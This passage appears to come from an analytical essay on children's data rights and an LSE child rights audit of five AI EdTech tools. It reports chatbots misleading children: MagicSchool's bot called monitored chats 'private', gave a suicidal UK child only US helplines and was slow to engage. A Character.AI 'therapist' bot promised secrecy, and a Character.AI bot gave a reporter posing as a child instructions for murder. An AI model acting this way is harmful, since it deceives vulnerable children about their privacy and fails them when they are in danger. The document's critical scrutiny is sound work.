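Article 5(1)(a) states the fairness requirement in one word, "fairly", and does not mention best interests. A critic can reasonably object that Atabey reads a whole programme of child-centred design into that word.

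Legal scholars read "fairness" broadly, though not always as broadly as Atabey does. Damian Clifford and Jef Ausloos, in *Data Protection and the Role of Fairness* (2018), find two elements in it, fair procedure and a fair balance between interests. Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Concept of Fairness in the GDPR* (2020), compared the regulation's official translations. The French text uses a word for loyalty and the German a phrase for good faith, and both suggest more than honest documentation. Malgieri concludes that fairness concerns the real effects of an imbalance of power, and that it requires measures to reduce the vulnerability of the people whose data are processed. This supports what Atabey says about pupils who cannot refuse a product. But a company can reduce a child's vulnerability without otherwise benefiting the child, so Malgieri's reading supports only part of her argument.

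British law gives her some further support. The Data Protection Act 2018, which required the ICO to write the Code, also required it to have regard to the UK's obligations under the Convention, so the best interests standard entered the Code with Parliament's authority. Under the Act, failing to follow the Code does not in itself make anyone liable, but courts and the ICO must take the Code into account where it is relevant. A company that ignores the best interests standard therefore gives the ICO strong evidence against it, but the ICO still has to prove a breach of the UK GDPR.

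Either side can use section 81 of the 2025 Act, which makes providers consider how best to protect and support children. Atabey could say that Parliament has now accepted the positive idea, since supporting children is more than not harming them. A critic could answer that Parliament would hardly have needed to add the duty if the word "fairly" already contained it, and that it put the duty in the article on design and left the fairness principle unchanged. The critic's argument is probably stronger as statutory interpretation. For a company designing its next product, the difference may be small, because it now has to think about supporting children under one article or the other. The difference would matter more in a dispute over the grade predictor, where the company could show that it had considered the pupils' interests before going ahead with a feature that did nothing for them.

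## Auditing five AI tools used by pupils

Between December 2024 and August 2025, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone opened pupil accounts on AI products and recorded what happened. The result was *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*. A child rights audit compares a product's claims, design and data practices with the rights in the UN Convention. "GenAI" is generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The team looked at five products:

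- Character.AI, where users chat with invented or real characters
- Grammarly, a writing assistant that also sells a detector for AI-written text
- MagicSchool AI, which offers more than 80 tools for teachers and more than 50 for pupils
- Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Teams and other Microsoft 365 programs
- Mind's Eye, which lets disabled people make pictures without a keyboard or mouse

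### How the audit worked

The UK has no official list of the EdTech its schools use, so Atabey and colleagues asked 16 experts, including teachers, academics, privacy engineers, data protection officers and a venture capital analyst, whether the selected tools matched what they saw in education. The team also wanted products with enough public evidence to test the companies' claims. This is sensible for an audit, but it favours products already in the news, such as Character.AI, which was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide when the work began.

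In March 2025 the team held a workshop with 5Rights Foundation youth ambassadors aged 14 to 21. The participants first associated AI in education with homework, searching and being accused of cheating. They found it hard to recognise the AI increasingly built into schools' own systems.

The researchers used each product as a pupil would and compared what they saw with the company's marketing, terms and privacy policy. For products that ran in a browser, they also used Ghostery, a tool that shows which other companies' tracking code is running on a web page. They made these checks in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025. They rated each product against 18 rights or groups of rights. The table shows how many times they gave each rating. "At risk" means the product could either support or undermine the right.

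| Tool | Clearly supported | At risk | Not realised or clearly infringed | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Grammarly | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| MagicSchool AI | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Mind's Eye | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The most common rating was "not enough evidence", which the team gave in 35 of 90 cases. It gave all five tools the worst rating for privacy, protection from exploitation, access to remedies and knowledge of rights, and rated all five "at risk" for education.

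### MagicSchool AI, from claim to verdict

MagicSchool AI described itself as "independently evaluated as the safest and most privacy-focused AI platform". To test this, the researchers opened an account for a 12-year-old and followed a link to an assignment from a teacher's account. Advertising and analytics cookies were on by default, and the consent screen highlighted "Accept all" in purple. Ghostery showed trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom, among others. When the researchers clicked on Intercom to see its connections, they found advertisers from adult websites, including erotic and "friend finder" sites.

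They also tested the chatbot that is meant to support pupils. In February 2025 it told a pupil that their conversations were "private", although MagicSchool's policies let schools read them and its help pages tell customers that a responsible adult always monitors the pupil version. When a researcher posed as a UK child with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave only US emergency contacts. In later testing it refused to engage until the researcher had prompted it several times, and it gave UK numbers only after the researcher corrected it. The teacher received no alert and would have had to open a summary of the chat to find out.

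Atabey and colleagues connect the tracking to the rights to privacy and protection from exploitation, and the helpline failure to the rights to information, health and safety. They conclude that MagicSchool infringes or fails to realise seven of the 18 rights and clearly supports none. They also record teachers' reports that it helps them plan lessons and make material accessible to pupils with different needs. The company claims a 28 per cent improvement in pupils meeting literacy expectations in one US school district, but the team found no explanation of how this was measured.

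The helpline finding is the strongest in the audit. Anyone could have repeated the test, and a single failure of this kind is serious. The finding about cookies is nearly as strong. The link to adult websites is weaker, because Intercom supplies messaging software to many kinds of business. A connection between Intercom and an erotic site shows that they deal with each other, but does not show that the site received any information about the child.

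Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families, was more favourable. It examined MagicSchool and three other AI assistants for teachers that August, and found benefits, along with moderate risks where schools used them without training and oversight. But it assessed tools for teachers, and the audit's worst findings concern the pupils' side. MagicSchool (2026) has since revised its privacy policy, effective 19 March 2026. Only another test with a pupil account could show whether the cookies are now off by default and whether the chatbot gives the right phone numbers.

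### The other four tools

Grammarly has the best evidence of educational benefit. Independent studies support its claim that it helps people learning English, and in one, students who used it outperformed a control group. However, most of this research is on university students, and it covers Grammarly's older grammar corrections more than its generative features. Grammarly's chatbot also passed the test that MagicSchool's failed, by giving a distressed "child" UK emergency numbers and advising them to talk to a trusted adult.

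Grammarly's data practices were worse. A Grammarly advert appeared while the researchers were using ChatGPT, even though they had opted out of tracking. They found advertising trackers on an education account, despite the company's promise not to use such pupils' data commercially. They also found that an account opened in Türkiye kept contributing data to product improvement by default after the child moved to the UK. Grammarly markets its AI detector to schools while warning teachers not to rely on it. A dyslexic pupil who used Grammarly only to correct some grammar could be accused of cheating. Grammarly's parent company, now called Superhuman, has since withdrawn a different feature, which imitated feedback from named academics without their permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

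Copilot can put a dense text into plain language, which helps pupils who are new to English, and it can describe images for blind pupils, though often inaccurately. Microsoft at first restricted Copilot to adults, then announced in May 2025 that it would allow users aged 13 and over. The team found no published child rights impact assessment for the change. Much of the criticism of Copilot comes from a risk assessment by SURF, the Dutch education sector's IT cooperative. SURF criticised Copilot, among other things, for not telling users when a safety filter had caused it to refuse an answer. The assessment did not consider children, because Microsoft did not yet offer them the service. The researchers themselves found advertising trackers, including Google's, when a child user visited the Copilot website.

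Mind's Eye did best of the five tools. Pupils can choose words by looking at them, and the software turns the words into a picture. In Scottish research from the BRAID project, teenagers with complex needs used it to express their interests and play with ideas of who they are. But one boy looking for "kick", as in kicking a ball, was repeatedly offered only "kill" or "kiss", and lost enthusiasm. Smartbox, which makes Mind's Eye, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share children's data with companies in its group in the US and EU. It didn't explain why, and the only way to refuse was not to consent at all.

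Character.AI is an odd choice for an audit of EdTech because it is mainly entertainment, and the team calls the evidence of its use in education mostly anecdotal. Teachers and pupils have used it in history lessons, creative writing and language practice, and some children have used it to rehearse difficult conversations. But a character that seems to care can keep a lonely child talking, and the child may come to depend on it. Here the team relied mostly on lawsuits and press reports. In one press report, a *Telegraph* reporter posing as a child received instructions for committing murder.

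### Character.AI after the audit

Character.AI has changed more than any of the other tools. In October 2025 it announced that it would no longer let under-18s "engage in open-ended chat with AI on our platform". NCOSE, a US campaign group against sexual exploitation, quoted the announcement in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* and added that the effectiveness of the company's age checks was still to be seen. The National Parents Union, a parents' group, welcomed the decision as "a good start" in its *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025).

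A year later the company filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its users' chats were also up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to US state attorneys general, the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The court has ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a newly formed firm had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million.

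Keeping children off the platform does not protect the data they have already entered. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that one of the platform's chatbots, posing as a therapist, promised testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". Atabey and colleagues had noted in a footnote the risks that arise when an EdTech company changes owner.

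### How far the evidence reaches

Atabey and colleagues call their results "indicative" and acknowledge how little they could see. They could not use Ghostery on Mind's Eye, because Ghostery works in a browser and Mind's Eye is an app. On web pages, Ghostery shows which companies are present but much less about what they do with the data. The privacy experts the team consulted thought no tool shows this accurately.

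The same three authors returned to the evidence in a 2026 MediaLaws article, this time focusing on the Age Appropriate Design Code. They found no tool fully conformed to its 15 standards. Default settings and institutional decisions weakened the children's apparent choices, and even the more inclusive tools often lacked privacy information a child could understand. The authors label their table of results as work in progress.

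The new table has a separate category for "insufficient publicly available information", which the 2025 version combined with partial compliance. In 2025 the team marked all five tools as violating the geolocation standard, which requires options that show others a child's location to be off by default. The new table gives all five a question mark on that standard. The earlier table therefore seems to have treated some missing information as a violation, and the revision is a clear improvement.

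A regulator would have left fewer questions open. An outside assessor sees only what a pupil sees and what the company publishes. The ICO can require a company to hand over its contracts and risk assessments and explain what happens on its servers. The company can respond before the ICO reaches a decision and can appeal afterwards. Because the law requires data controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, the ICO can also hold a lack of records against a company, while an outside assessor can only report that the company published none. When Atabey and colleagues write that a practice violates the law, this is an informed legal opinion and a good reason for the ICO to investigate, but not a finding of liability. The ICO's own EdTech audits are weaker in another respect, because they don't name the companies.

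LSE's press release, *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), was less careful than the audit. It states that none of the tools complied with UK data protection regulation, whereas the audit says that none was *fully* aligned with it. The release opens by naming Grammarly and Character.AI as examples of apps whose users are tracked by adult website advertisers, but the audit describes such tracking only for MagicSchool. The release quotes Atabey as saying that children's perspectives were "largely excluded" from the design of all the tools. The audit's text makes the same claim, but its table has "not enough evidence" for every tool on children's right to be heard. A company may have consulted children without publishing anything about it.

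The 5Rights Foundation paid for the audit, provided the young people for the workshop and helped to run it. Its head of UK affairs was among the reviewers the authors thank. The press release came out as the House of Lords was preparing to debate Beeban Kidron's amendments on EdTech. These ties are relevant mainly to the choice of Character.AI and the decision to make pornography the lead topic of the publicity.

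The audit includes no replies from the companies, although the authors invited comments and offered to update it. None of the five appears to have responded publicly. This makes it hard to know which of the observed practices were mistakes, which the companies have since corrected, and which they would defend.

### What the authors want

Atabey and colleagues want mandatory assessments of the effects on children's rights and data before a school introduces an AI tool or a company adds AI to an existing tool. They want public authorities to keep an approved list of EdTech that meets standards for teaching, data protection, accessibility and safeguarding. They also want children to take part in decisions about design and use, and to have a way to complain that they can understand. They recommend the latter because no tool in the audit gave children an adequate way to report a problem or exercise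 their data rights.

5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025, offers practical guidance for developers. It builds on the 2023 Alan Turing Institute report and lists Atabey and Livingstone among its contributors. The code is voluntary, unlike the ICO's, and also covers AI systems that affect children without being designed for them. It sets nine criteria: a system must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, and it must provide redress and uphold children's rights.

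Most of the document describes a process that covers a system from the first preparations, through data, development and deployment, to its retirement. At each stage, people with the right skills and authority must identify the foreseeable risks to children and deal with them. For example, a company preparing to offer a support chatbot in a new country would have to ask what the chatbot does when a child there mentions suicide. Asking this would probably have revealed the problem with MagicSchool's US phone numbers before any pupil saw them. But the code is voluntary, so companies can choose not to ask. 5Rights Foundation presents it partly as a model for future regulation.

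### The case for wider use

Critics of strict rules can find some of their best evidence in the audit itself. Mind's Eye lets a child who cannot hold a pencil make a picture. A newly arrived pupil can get a worksheet in simpler English from Copilot without waiting for the teacher. In separate research by the same centre, Mariya Stoilova found that children in the global South used generative AI for learning, problem-solving and emotional support while "actively spotting its mistakes" (quoted in an LSE press release, 2025). They also wanted safer designs.

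Exclusion therefore has a drawback, which Atabey and colleagues acknowledge even for Character.AI. General comment No. 25 allows restrictions on children's freedom of expression online only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. A ban on open-ended chat that protects a lonely 14-year-old from a manipulative "friend" also stops another from writing stories with invented characters. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a US technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans and age verification repeat ineffective social media policies, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

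This is a good argument against banning pupils from using AI, but Atabey and her co-authors mostly ask for mandatory assessments and private default settings, which would leave the useful features in place. Mind's Eye can draw a picture without sharing data across a corporate group, and advertising trackers don't help pupils learn English. The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof. Atabey and her co-authors want a precautionary approach, with evidence before use. But if schools had to wait for good studies of every product, disabled pupils might wait years for a tool that would help them now.

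Whether AI helps pupils learn depends largely on how they use it, according to the European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (September 2026). In the experiments it summarises, students who engaged constructively with generative AI and used it to add to their own knowledge tended to learn more. Those who took its output at face value could learn less. The Commission says that PISA 2025, the latest round of the OECD's international study of 15-year-olds, confirmed this. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than PISA, because pupils who use AI thoughtfully in everyday life may already be stronger students.

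This supports the audit's "at risk" rating for education more than it supports enthusiasm or alarm. It also complicates the call for evidence of educational benefit to guide the use of AI in schools, which 5Rights Foundation (2026) made in a joint statement in July. One pupil can ask Copilot to explain a difficult paragraph and then write their own essay about it, while another asks Copilot to write the essay. An approved list that described Copilot only as beneficial would be wrong about one of them. The list would have to specify the task, the pupils' age and what the teacher does, and studies of children in UK schools at that level of detail are still scarce.
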